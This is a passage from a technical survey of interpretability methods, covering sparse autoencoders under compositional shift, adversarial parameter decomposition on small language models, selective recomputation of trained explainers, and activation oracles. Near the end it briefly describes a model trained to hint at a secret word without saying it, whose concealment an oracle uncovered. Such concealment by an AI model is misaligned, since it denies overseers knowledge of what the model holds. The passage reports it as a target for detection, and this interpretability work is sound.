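Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units and trained it on three features in two dimensions. It recovered the features' strengths almost perfectly for combinations seen in training. When tested on a new combination, it assigned every activation to one of the training combinations. The shared explainer therefore missed what was new about these inputs, and this failure could not be detected from its results on familiar data.

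The dictionary probably did not cause the failure in this small test, because the SAE could hardly have recovered the familiar strengths with wrong directions. A search using the same dictionary should therefore have found the new combination.

### Replacing the encoder and replacing the dictionary

The larger experiments point to a different cause. Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from 50 to 10,000 features, usually with 10 active at a time. In training, the features active alongside feature 1 always came from the first half of the feature list, while in the test they came from the second half. Each activation contained enough numbers for a search to recover the code in principle, such as 47 numbers for 100 features.

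The score is again the correlation between learned and true strengths, so 1 means perfect recovery. The comparison varied both the dictionary and the method of finding the code.

| How the method finds the code | Dictionary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE encoder | Learned by the SAE | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Search from zero | Learned by the SAE | about 0.15–0.4 |
| Search from the encoder's code | Learned by the SAE | about 0.15–0.4 |
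| Search from zero | Learned by sparse coding | about 0.75–0.95 |
| Search from zero | True dictionary | 0.95 or more |

The last row is an oracle because it uses the true dictionary, which nobody has in practice. Its search remained near-perfect even with 10,000 features, which shows that the task is solvable. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a search made little difference, but replacing its dictionary changed the results a great deal. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies in the dictionary, whose directions were wrong although their lengths were right.

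More training data did not fix the SAEs' poor scores. With 100 features, sparse coding's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training activations to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE fell below 0.1. These scores are for familiar combinations, so a large part of the SAEs' failure was unrelated to new combinations.

Another test measured how well a classifier could tell from the codes whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5. On new combinations, its accuracy was 88% with codes from sparse coding, 68% with the raw activations, and lower still with SAE codes.

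Sparse coding also failed on larger problems. Its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, though it was similar for familiar and new combinations. That experiment used only 5,000 training activations with 10 active features each, so a typical feature occurred about five times, which may explain much of the fall.

These tests also used poor SAEs. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU versions activated about 90% of them when only 10 were truly active, which suggests their sparsity penalty was too weak.

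The TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features, was an exception. With 100 features, its dictionary was close to the true one (an average cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical directions). Sparse coding that started from this dictionary initially scored 0.87 on new combinations and reached 0.94 after five rounds of updates, while a random start needed about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Yet the TopK encoder's choices of active features were right only about half the time, so most of the error in this case seems to have come from the encoder.

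### Two abstracts with opposite conclusions

Different versions of the paper give different causes for the failure. The ICML abstract calls it "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem". The abstract in the August 2026 UAI proceedings attributes it to amortization and reports that searching on each activation substantially improves results on new combinations, even with an SAE's dictionary.

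Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a substantial improvement. In tests with 5,000 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the strength of the search's sparsity penalty. At the best setting, the search raised the score for some SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, which still left most of the gap to the oracle's score of about 0.95.

The answer also depends on how good the dictionary is. Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) made the same replacement with far more training data, a million artificial activations of 768 numbers each, with about 60 features active at a time. They didn't hold out any feature combinations, so their results cover only familiar data.

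| SAE and number of features | Match between learned and true directions | Code score, encoder | Code score, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| ReLU, 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| ReLU, 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| ReLU, 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |
| TopK, 3,072 | 0.982 | 0.862 | 0.947 |
| TopK, 6,144 | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.669 |
| TopK, 9,216 | 0.227 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
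| TopK, 12,288 | 0.181 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

When the dictionary was nearly right, the encoder caused most of the remaining error, and the search removed it. The search helped little when the dictionary was badly wrong, because it had almost no useful features to choose from. If replacing the encoder of a real SAE brings no improvement, that therefore doesn't show the encoder was good, since the dictionary may be bad.

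The encoder can also make the dictionary bad, because the two train together. Choi and colleagues tested this with ConSDL, a method that searches for each activation's code throughout training. It recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including those with 12,288 features. However, ConSDL makes two other changes. It re-estimates the strengths of the selected features without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small, and it discourages features that are active together from pointing in similar directions.

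On real activations from the language model Pythia-160M, searching alone left 9,767 of 12,288 features permanently inactive, and the similarity between dictionaries from different runs was only 0.29. Re-estimating the strengths raised the similarity to 0.84 and left no inactive features.

### How familiar combinations distort the dictionary

A dictionary can itself store combinations from its training data as single features. Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions and always occur together at strength 1. Two separate dictionary features reproduce the activation with a total strength of 2, while one merged feature pointing halfway between them needs only 1.41, so a penalty on total strength favours the merged feature. A limit on the number of active features also favours it, because it uses one instead of two. *C²R* (2026) proves for two features that the usual sparsity penalties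 favour mixed features when reconstruction is equally good.

The dictionary has no direction for feature 1 alone, so if feature 1 later occurs with feature 3, a search will use the merged feature or leave feature 1 out, however long it runs. Searching during training doesn't avoid the problem, because it minimizes the same penalty.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, studied correlated features on a larger scale. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 features, some of which can occur only when a more general feature does. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model represents. Stronger correlations improved reconstruction but made the learned features slightly worse at detecting the true ones.

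The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88 at this task, while linear probes trained on the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed. MP-SAEs reconstructed activations best but recovered features poorly, in line with their results on Gemma. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the directions overlap more, the MP-SAEs' reconstructions improved but their features became worse.

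An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variation in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the true features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one setting. The task was unusually hard because each activation had only 100 numbers to represent 3,200 features, 20 of them active. A reliable search would need about 200 numbers per activation, by the rule of thumb that fits Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results.

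SAEs are worst at recovering rare features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test in which some features occurred far more often than others. The SAEs recovered 7% to 9% of the true feature directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The review cautions that such percentages depend on the rule for matching learned features to true ones.

### The independence assumption

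The penalty on total strength can be read as an assumption about which codes are likely. If a code's probability falls exponentially with its total strength, then for two strengths

exp(−λ(z₁ + z₂)) = exp(−λz₁) × exp(−λz₂).

If a joint probability is a product of one factor per feature, the features are independent. The penalty therefore implies that the presence of one feature doesn't change the probability of another.

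*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* applies this reasoning to the patches of an image. An SAE's loss adds up the penalties of all patches, so shuffling the patches doesn't change it. But neighbouring patches are usually related, as when a patch of grass lies next to more grass. Because the loss doesn't reward consistency between neighbours, an SAE may split one object among several features or leave holes in the area where a feature is active.

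The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into a part predicted from neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. Its loss encourages the predicted parts of neighbouring patches to be similar. On artificial images, it recovered concepts better than standard TopK SAEs in all 300 comparisons and better than ReLU SAEs in 85.7% of them.

The paper compared the best feature for each labelled concept with a linear probe, using activations from the vision model DINOv2. With TopK, the feature's F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of the probe's F1. Reconstruction got worse, especially for fine spatial detail, so the method might blur a small region that differs from its surroundings.

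Spatial-SAE still uses a trained encoder. Replacing the encoder with a search that handles each patch separately would not fix the fragmentation, because such a search assumes that patches are independent, as a standard SAE does. In this case, a better explanation requires information from outside the single activation.

### Tests on Pythia and Gemma

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse coding on two language models, using eight text classification datasets. On Pythia-70M, among the methods that don't use labels, only sparse coding produced features that supported more accurate classifiers than the raw activations did. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets.

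These results show that sparse coding can work on real activations, but they don't test compositional shift. The true features of both models are unknown, so nobody can hold out a particular combination of features or check whether a code is correct. A classifier may also succeed by using features that only correlate with the labelled concept.

The small amount of training data may also have favoured sparse coding. The Pythia-70M dictionaries had 2,048 features and were trained on only 50,000 tokens, and in the artificial tests sparse coding needed far fewer examples than SAEs. Choi and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens and found no such advantage. On Pythia-160M, classifiers that used one feature had an average AUC of 0.73 with both ConSDL and the best SAEs. With five features, the average was 0.78 with ConSDL and 0.80 with the best SAEs.

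The artificial experiments also assume that a model represents a new combination by adding its features' directions. *Beyond Decodability* found that vision models trained from scratch often lack this additive structure, even when a linear classifier can recover the features from their activations. The structure appeared only when the training data was highly diverse. If a language model represents an unfamiliar combination differently, a search that adds dictionary directions could decode it incorrectly too, even with the right direction for every feature.

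## Which model parameters matter on a given prompt

A sparse code describes what a model represents at one layer, but not which weights produced the output. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into many simple parts and estimates which of them the model needs on each input. As with sparse autoencoders, the whole dataset shares one set of parts, so the choice between a search and a trained network applies only to estimating which parts matter on a given input.

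Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write a weight matrix W as a sum of C rank-one matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each part measures how far the incoming activation points in direction v and writes a proportional amount in direction u. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

A part's causal importance g on an input is 0 if removing the part leaves the output unchanged and 1 if the model needs all of it. Measuring g for every part and every input would take far too long, so a network trained together with the parts predicts it.

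### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Most of the masks discussed so far keep some parts and remove all the others together. Parameter decomposition uses a stricter rule, in which each part's mask is

m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 always stays at full strength. A part with importance 0 can have any strength, and the output must stay the same whatever combination of strengths the unneeded parts have.

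Suppose a model's output is 2 + 3a − 3b, where a and b are the masks of two parts whose effects cancel out. The output is 2 whether both parts are kept or both are removed, so a search that only tests removing both would classify them as unneeded. Removing only the second part changes the output to 5, so both parts are important under the stricter rule.

The rule would also reduce hindsight bias in the digit example, 8 1 8 3 8 1. A single 8 would no longer pass, because putting back the two 1s without the other 8s changes the answer to no. The smallest set that passes would be all three 8s, which still leaves out the 1s because removing them can't turn a yes into a no.

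Nobody can test every combination, so the 2025 method draws each r at random. It minimizes a weighted sum of four losses:

- the squared difference between W and the sum of its parts
- the change in the model's output when every matrix has masked parts
- the same change when only one matrix at a time has masked parts
- the sum of the importances, each raised to a power p

The last loss is the sparsity penalty. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small artificial models whose mechanisms they knew.

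Random draws seldom include the worst combinations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found that after training with random draws alone, some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), adds an adversary that adjusts r by gradient ascent to change the output as much as possible.

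VPD's training loss gives equal weight to random and adversarial removal and keeps the penalty on importance. It also penalizes the difference between W and the sum of the parts, and adds a penalty for parts that matter often. With this last penalty, one part that matters on half of all tokens adds more to the loss than two parts that each matter on a quarter, which discourages VPD from combining unrelated mechanisms in one part.

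Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, and about 10,000 of these were still in use after training. On average, 205 parts had nonzero importance at each token. Keeping only those parts raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. Keeping only the selected parts therefore loses some of the model's ability even without an adversary.

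The importance network's reported dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as in the model it explains. It also receives the activations from every layer and position, including those of later words. GraphMask avoided hindsight bias partly by restricting such information. VPD instead relies on the masking rule, which penalizes the importance network for dropping a part if some combination of removals then changes the output.

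### "The princess lost her crown"

After the words "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The trained network's importances cover everything the model predicts at every position, so Bushnaq and colleagues ran a further search on this prompt to isolate the parts behind "her". They froze the parts, started from the trained network's importances and adjusted them for 2,000 steps to minimize

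−log(probability of "her") + λ × (penalty on the importances).

One version of the search kept 6 parts. It used the importances as masks, which in effect removes all the unneeded parts together. Another version used random and adversarial removal and kept 150 parts. The table shows the probability of "her" for both results.

| How the test treats the unneeded parts | 6 parts kept | 150 parts kept |
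|---|---|---|
| Removes them together | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removes random amounts of each | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removes them adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six parts give a plausible account of the prediction. Four of them carry information about "princess" to the position of "lost", where the model predicts the next word. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. Removing just one of the first four from the intact model changes its top prediction to "his". The six parts also predict "her" after "The lady lost". So the model uses these parts, but like the single 8, they are only a fraction of what it uses. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six parts can't suppress other pathways in the model that favour different words.

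A search with random removal didn't solve the problem. It kept 14 parts, and adversarial removal again lowered the probability of "her" below 0.0005. In an Alignment Forum post about the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding the important parts of a network. Those methods use random removal or remove as much as they can.

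The adversary may create a damaged model so unlike the original that its failures reveal little about the original. A second prompt, "< u , v >", checks this more directly. The model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one layer's attention output parts from the intact model at the position of "v", the probability fell to 0.015, so the model relied on them. When they removed the same parts from the pruned set, with all the unneeded parts gone, the probability stayed at about 1. When the unneeded parts were instead removed adversarially, it fell to 0.021. Only the adversarial test, then, showed the same reliance on those parts as the intact model.

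The 6-part and 150-part results both come from searches on a single prompt, so searching on one prompt doesn't by itself produce the smaller result. Besides the adversary, the two searches also differ in their penalty on importance. It was about 11 times heavier in the search that kept six parts, which probably explains some of the difference in size. On the bracket prompt, the penalty was only twice as heavy, and the searches kept 14 and 158 parts.

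The 150 parts are incomplete too. Adversarial removal still lowers the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 0.443 in only four steps. The search also rewards a high probability of "her", regardless of the original model's probability. A part that raises the probability of "his" can therefore have an importance of 0 without penalty, because the adversary can do no more harm with it than leave it in place, as in the original model. The 1s dropped out of the digit example for the same reason. This would explain why the probability rises to 1.000 when only the 150 parts remain, since the parts that held it at 0.586 have been removed. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative objective that preserves the probabilities of all possible next words, which should keep such parts.

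Explanations of similar prompts overlap. The adversarial search kept 160 parts for "The prince lost his crown" and 150 for the princess prompt, and 95 parts appeared in both at the same positions.

### One made-up part for every input

Bushnaq and colleagues use a thought experiment to explain why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination. Each input in the dataset gets its own part, which gives the right output on that input and has an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One leftover part, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output with one part per input, but it is only a lookup table and contains no information about how the model works.

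A tiny model shows where it fails. The model's output is 2x₁ + 3x₂, so its weights are (2, 3). Its outputs for the inputs A = (1, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 1) are 5, 8 and 7. The weights (5, 0) give the right output for A, (0, 4) for B and (0, 7) for C. These three sets of weights sum to (5, 11), so the part left over when the sum is subtracted from the model's weights is (−3, −8).

| Parts in use on input A | Combined weights | Output (correct: 5) |
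|---|---|---|
| A's part | (5, 0) | 5 |
| All four parts | (2, 3) | 5 |
| A's part and B's part | (5, 4) | 9 |
| A's part and the leftover | (2, −8) | −6 |

The lookup table passes if the test removes either all the unneeded parts or none of them. It even scores better than the natural decomposition into (2, 0) and (0, 3), which needs both parts on every input. But the lookup table fails if the test removes only some of the unneeded parts.

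Choosing different made-up parts doesn't help here. B's part (p, q) is removable on A and C only if it contributes nothing to either output, so p + q = 0 and 2p + q = 0. The only solution is p = q = 0, and a part with zero weights can't produce the 8 required on B.

The rule also lets us combine explanations of different inputs. A part needed on only one of two inputs is removable on the other, so adding it there doesn't change the output. Together, the parts needed on either input therefore reproduce both outputs.

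However, the rule excludes lookup tables only if there are enough inputs. If the dataset contained just A and B, the parts (10, −5) and (−8, 8) would satisfy the rule. They add up to (2, 3), and each gives the right output on its own input and zero on the other. Two weights provide enough freedom to separate two inputs perfectly. A large dataset removes that freedom, so excluding lookup tables depends on shared training as well as on the masking rule.

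In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They note that when a dataset exercises only a small share of the model, the unused parts can take on computations that the original model never performed. To discourage this, they masked random subsets of the layers during training. Suppressing the parts specific to one athlete then lowered the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the probability of the other athlete's sport.

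### The adversary can overfit too

An adversary that searches on one input has the same weakness as a mask optimized on one image. Suppose that 1,000 unused parts each shift the output by 0.01, up or down at random. With all of them in place, the shifts mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the roughly 500 parts with upward shifts gets a total of about 5, which makes the unused parts wrongly appear to matter.

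This situation is realistic because in superposition, inactive mechanisms add a little noise to one another. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the adversary should reveal systematic faults, where the same removals cause errors on many inputs, so they make it share its choices across inputs. On another input, the shifts in the example have different signs, so those from the same 500 parts typically add up to only about 0.2.

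In training, each place in a batch has its own values of r, which carry over to the next batch while the text in that place changes. The adversary updates them three times per batch, so it has little time to adapt to any one text. But the parts and importances change at the same time, and the adversary could get stuck with a weak strategy. So for evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start a new adversary on each batch, run it for longer and make it use the same choices for every text in the batch. Sharing these choices has the regularizing effect that Dabkowski and Gal described, although here it constrains the test rather than the explainer.

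### What the trained network misses

In the 2025 method, each part had its own tiny importance network, whose only input was the part's activation at that position, a single number. Christensen and Smith use the text "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" to illustrate why this is a problem. If both uses of "bank" have the same internal representation, such a network has to give them the same importance, though the second probably matters more for what follows "manager". The problem should be worst in the first layers, where the model has done little to distinguish the two uses. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the importance networks could use information from other words. VPD's importance network receives the whole text.

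A larger network can still be wrong about an individual input, and the search on a single prompt can't fully correct the error. With only one prompt, the adversary can't share its choices across inputs, so Bushnaq and colleagues let it control only the parts to which the trained network gave nonzero importance on that prompt. The other parts get random strengths, and the search can't add them to the explanation.

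Suppose one part matters only for the name of an obscure restaurant, and the trained network gives it an importance of 0 even when the name appears. The adversary can't target that part and the search can't select it, so the explanation would miss it however long the search ran. The random strengths would disturb the output, but the search could respond only by keeping other parts. A search that started from all the parts could find the missed part, but its adversary could also exploit noise in thousands of inactive parts.

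### Longer attacks and larger models

VPD's robustness also depends on how long the adversary runs. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original model's, using one batch of 128 texts.

| Steps of adversarial optimization | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps or more, the adversary can therefore make the output much worse than this uniform guess while changing only parts that the trained network scores as at least partly removable.

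Noise in a single text can't explain the damage, because the adversary had to use the same choices for all 128 texts. But it adjusts tens of thousands of numbers, so it could still have fit chance features of those texts. Applying the same choices to new texts would show how much of the damage is systematic.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because that would count noise as important. They have no firm answer to how much is enough, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people are likely to make when studying or editing a model. I think that standard is reasonable for editing. It gives weaker support for a claim that the model did not use some part on a given prompt, because the part's role may show up only under an unlikely combination of removals.

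Results on larger models are discouraging so far. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one matrix in each of three language models. They gave a judge model four texts on which a part was active and one text from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's parts, the judge was right 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B. With their own method, which ties each part to a feature of the language model's activations, it was right 57% to 68% of the time.

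In a second test, Cao and colleagues removed parts to change chosen features, and VPD's parts did no better than random ones. This test puts VPD at a disadvantage because the features came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the matrix's own output, while VPD is designed to preserve only the model's final output. The odd-one-out test doesn't have this problem. However, Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion for the original four-layer model. Also, neither test measures whether the importances are faithful.

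VPD's penalties favour parts that matter on only a few tokens. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post questioned whether the method relies too heavily on this, since the mechanisms most worth understanding may be active on many tokens. But the penalties don't exclude commonly used parts, and in the four-layer model, one part was important on more than a quarter of all tokens.

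## Finding and correcting the inputs a trained explainer gets wrong

VPD's importance network could give a score of 0 to a part of the model that matters only for one restaurant's name. Any trained explainer can make this mistake when the model's behavior on one input comes from a mechanism that similar inputs don't use, which is called example-specific behavior. Searching on every input would lose the compute that amortization saves. It takes less compute to find the inputs that the explainer gets wrong and do extra work only on those.

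Average scores are little help in finding them. Suppose an explainer has a loss of 0.01 on 9,999 inputs and a loss of 5 on one more. The mean loss is

(9,999 × 0.01 + 5) / 10,000 = 0.0105,

compared with 0.0100 if the last input had been like the rest. Retraining with another random seed could easily change the mean by more than that. If such inputs make up one in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing even one.

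A high loss doesn't prove that the model's behavior is example-specific, because some inputs are hard to explain. If a model labels a long review negative because of forty mildly negative words, every short explanation of that label will have a high loss. The amortization gap helps separate the two cases. A search might lower the loss from 5 to 0.1 on an input with example-specific behavior, but only from 5 to 4.8 on the review.

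The gap can also be small when the explanation is wrong. Suppose the explainer marks "cold" and "slow" in a review of the obscure restaurant, and those two words alone are enough to produce a negative label. A search that finds the restaurant's name keeps one word instead of two, so the gap is only the penalty for one word. A more direct test is to add the name to a positive review and see whether the label turns negative.

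The choice of training data can make unusual behavior even harder to catch. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer for models that reason step by step about images. It predicts how much hiding each image region would change the model's words. On average it was about as faithful as methods that took roughly 70 to 120 times as long, but its training features came only from examples that the model had answered correctly. Wrong answers are often the ones people most want explained, and the model may have reached some of them in ways that the explainer's training data didn't cover.

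### Predicting where the explainer will be wrong

In *Selective Explanations*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024) tested a way to detect when a network trained to predict Shapley values gives a bad explanation, without computing the correct one. In one example, a classifier labelled a lukewarm pizza review negative. The reference explanation, which took thousands of runs of the classifier, attributed the label to "not amazing". The trained explainer missed that phrase and wrongly marked "Better than".

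No natural cutoff separates right explanations from wrong ones, so the error was measured as more of the trained explainer's answers were accepted. The table shows the mean squared distance from the reference. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Task | All inputs | Half with the lowest predicted error | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census records | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
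| Popularity of news articles | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Toxicity of short texts | 0.032 | 0.007 | 0.057 |

On the census and toxicity tasks, the worse half had about eight times the error of the better half, so the average describes neither half well.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues predicted the explainer's error in two ways. For deep uncertainty, they trained the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and measured how much the 20 explanations of an input varied, averaged over the features. For learned uncertainty, they trained a second network to predict the squared difference between the explainer's output and a sampled estimate. On the two text tasks, learned uncertainty ranked the explanations almost as well as an oracle with access to the true errors.

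Both measures are weak on example-specific behavior. If the restaurant's name is rare in the training data, twenty explainers may all give it a value near zero, and deep uncertainty would then be low because they agree. Learned uncertainty is also amortized, so it predicts the typical error on similar inputs. For text, it is computed from the average of the word representations, and a single name in a 100-word review contributes only 1% of that average. Both measures should work best on kinds of input that are consistently difficult.

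### Choosing what to recompute

The user picks a coverage α, the share of inputs that will keep the trained explainer's answer. The cutoff is the uncertainty level below which a share α of a separate calibration set falls, and every input above it gets a fresh estimate from a sampler. If the sampler needs n runs of the model, and the trained explainer counts as one run, the average cost per input is

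1 + (1 − α) × n.

For example, with a 32-run sampler and a budget of 9 runs per input, α must be at least 75%. The rule always recomputes the same share of inputs, regardless of how many explanations are wrong.

The new estimate doesn't replace the old one. Instead, the method blends them:

explanation = λ × (trained answer) + (1 − λ) × (sampled answer).

It sorts inputs into groups with similar uncertainty and gives each group the λ that brings the blend closest to a second sampled estimate on the calibration data. Suppose the trained answers in a group have an average squared error of 1, the sampled answers have 3, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. The best λ is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75, and the blend's error is

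0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75,

which is lower than either error alone.

Blending worked better than plain replacement in the experiments. On the news and toxicity tasks, the sampler was less accurate than the trained explainer, so replacing the explainer's answers with the sampler's increased the average error, while blending the two reduced it.

But λ is chosen for a group of inputs, so when the trained explainer is unusually wrong on one of them, the blend keeps part of that error and can be less accurate than the sampler alone. If the trained answer on one input in the example has an error of 16 instead of 1, the blend's error there is 0.75² × 16 + 0.25² × 3, or about 9.2, compared with 3 for the sampler.

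The worst explanations did improve overall. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues recomputed 20% of the Yelp explanations, the worst 4% agreed better with the reference rankings than the worst 10% had before. The Yelp test set probably had about 1,000 reviews, so the worst 4% is about 40 reviews. This is good evidence about failures that affect a few percent of inputs, but almost no evidence about failures that affect one input in 10,000.

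### Starting a search from the trained answer

Sampling suits Shapley values, which have a formula. For explanations that minimize a loss, the natural correction is to use the trained answer as the starting point for a short search:

e₀ = g(x), then eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − (step size) × (gradient of L at eₜ).

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018) developed this approach in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*. A few gradient steps improve the encoder's output for each data point. Training backpropagates through those steps, so the encoder learns to produce starting points from which a short search works well.

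*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents an image explainer with optional refinement. Its network gives every pixel an importance and is trained directly on two common test scores. The deletion score is the average probability of the class as pixels are removed from the image, most important first, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability as pixels are added to a blank image in the same order, so higher is better.

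Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, and sorting has no useful gradient. Schinagl and colleagues therefore divided each image into a grid of regions and used a soft version of sorting, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. To refine an explanation, they adjust the network's weights for a few steps on that image and then run it again.

Three steps improved the deletion score from 0.138 to 0.122 and the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649. The time per image rose from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds. Training took about 4.5 hours, and the number of explanations needed to recover that time is

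(training time) / (baseline's time per image − explainer's time per image).

MDA optimizes the order of patches separately for each image. TIS and ViT-CX measure how the output changes when patches are missing.

| Baseline | Seconds per image | Break-even without refinement | Break-even with three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.6 | 1,190 | 1,240 |
| TIS | 1.17 | 14,070 | 26,130 |
| ViT-CX | 0.86 | 19,190 | 51,760 |

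These counts use elapsed time. The 4.5 hours of training ran on four graphics processors, while the times per image were measured on one. Counting processor time instead would make every break-even point about four times higher, if we ignore the difference between the two processor models.

Refining only doubtful cases would keep most of the time saved. If one image in five gets three refinement steps, the average time is 0.122 seconds, and the break-even point against ViT-CX is about 22,000 images instead of 51,760. This assumes that an uncertainty measure that is quick to compute can identify the images that need refining.

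Schinagl and colleagues also tested whether refinement can reveal something the explainer missed. They fine-tuned a classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses appeared with a small white circle, and it learned to use the circle. They applied an explainer they had trained on the original classifier. At first, the explainer highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. Over five refinement steps, the importance moved towards the circle.

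The explainer was bound to fail at first, because it receives only the image and the class and would give the same answer for both classifiers. The circle was also a shortcut for a whole class. Even so, the examples show that a few steps on one image can correct a wrong expectation, at least when the model relies on a feature as distinct as a white circle.

### Does refinement bring back the failures of search?

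Refining a trained explainer's mask can make the explanation less faithful, because refinement lowers the same loss the explainer was trained on. Given enough steps, a search that starts from a mask with both "terrible" and "awful" can lower the loss by dropping one of them, even though the mask with both words was more faithful.

Schinagl and colleagues' scores have no size penalty, and the deletion score gives some protection because it stays high until all the redundant evidence is gone. But the scores can still miss evidence against the output. For the digits 8 1 8 3 8 1, any order that starts with the three 8s gets perfect deletion and insertion scores, so the scores don't distinguish the 1s, which the network counted, from the 3, which it ignored.

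A search can also raise the score without improving the explanation. The best available check comes from moving explainers between two image classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. The table gives the score that refinement optimizes, the difference between insertion and deletion, and a related score that it doesn't optimize, which also depends on the size of the importances. Higher is better for both.

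| Classifier | Explainer | Optimized score | Related score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | Trained for B/16 | 0.715 | 0.471 |
| B/16 | Trained for B/32 | 0.650 | 0.417 |
| B/16 | Trained for B/32, three refinement steps | 0.739 | 0.427 |
| B/32 | Trained for B/32 | 0.723 | 0.589 |
| B/32 | Trained for B/16 | 0.683 | 0.544 |
| B/32 | Trained for B/16, three refinement steps | 0.737 | 0.590 |

On B/32, refinement improved the optimized score and the related score by similar amounts. On B/16, it raised the optimized score above that of the explainer trained for that classifier but barely changed the related score, as would be expected if part of the gain came from fitting the score. Three refinement steps keep the explanation close to the trained explainer's output, which limits both the damage and how far the search can correct a bad starting point.

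### Explainers that answer in words

Explainers that describe a model's activations in ordinary language often have no reference or score to check against, unlike Shapley networks and image explainers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In their main example, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word, "tree".

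The training tasks included yes/no questions, such as whether a text is positive. A post also titled *Activation Oracles* describes another task, predicting the text just before or after the activation. This task needs no labels, so it is easy to scale up, but it also teaches the oracle to reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, a shortcut called text inversion. The answer may be correct, but anyone with the text could have given it.

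Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether oracles that read a model's internal states provide privileged information. They define this as information one can get from those states but not by giving the model text and reading its replies. They asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. An oracle built on Llama 3.1 was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the text. With a second model, Ministral, the text-only copy was right 68% of the time and the oracle 61%.

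They then trained a network to reconstruct the text from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstruction. This worked about as well as the oracle on most of the six kinds of fact. These questions therefore can't show whether an oracle reports anything beyond the text.

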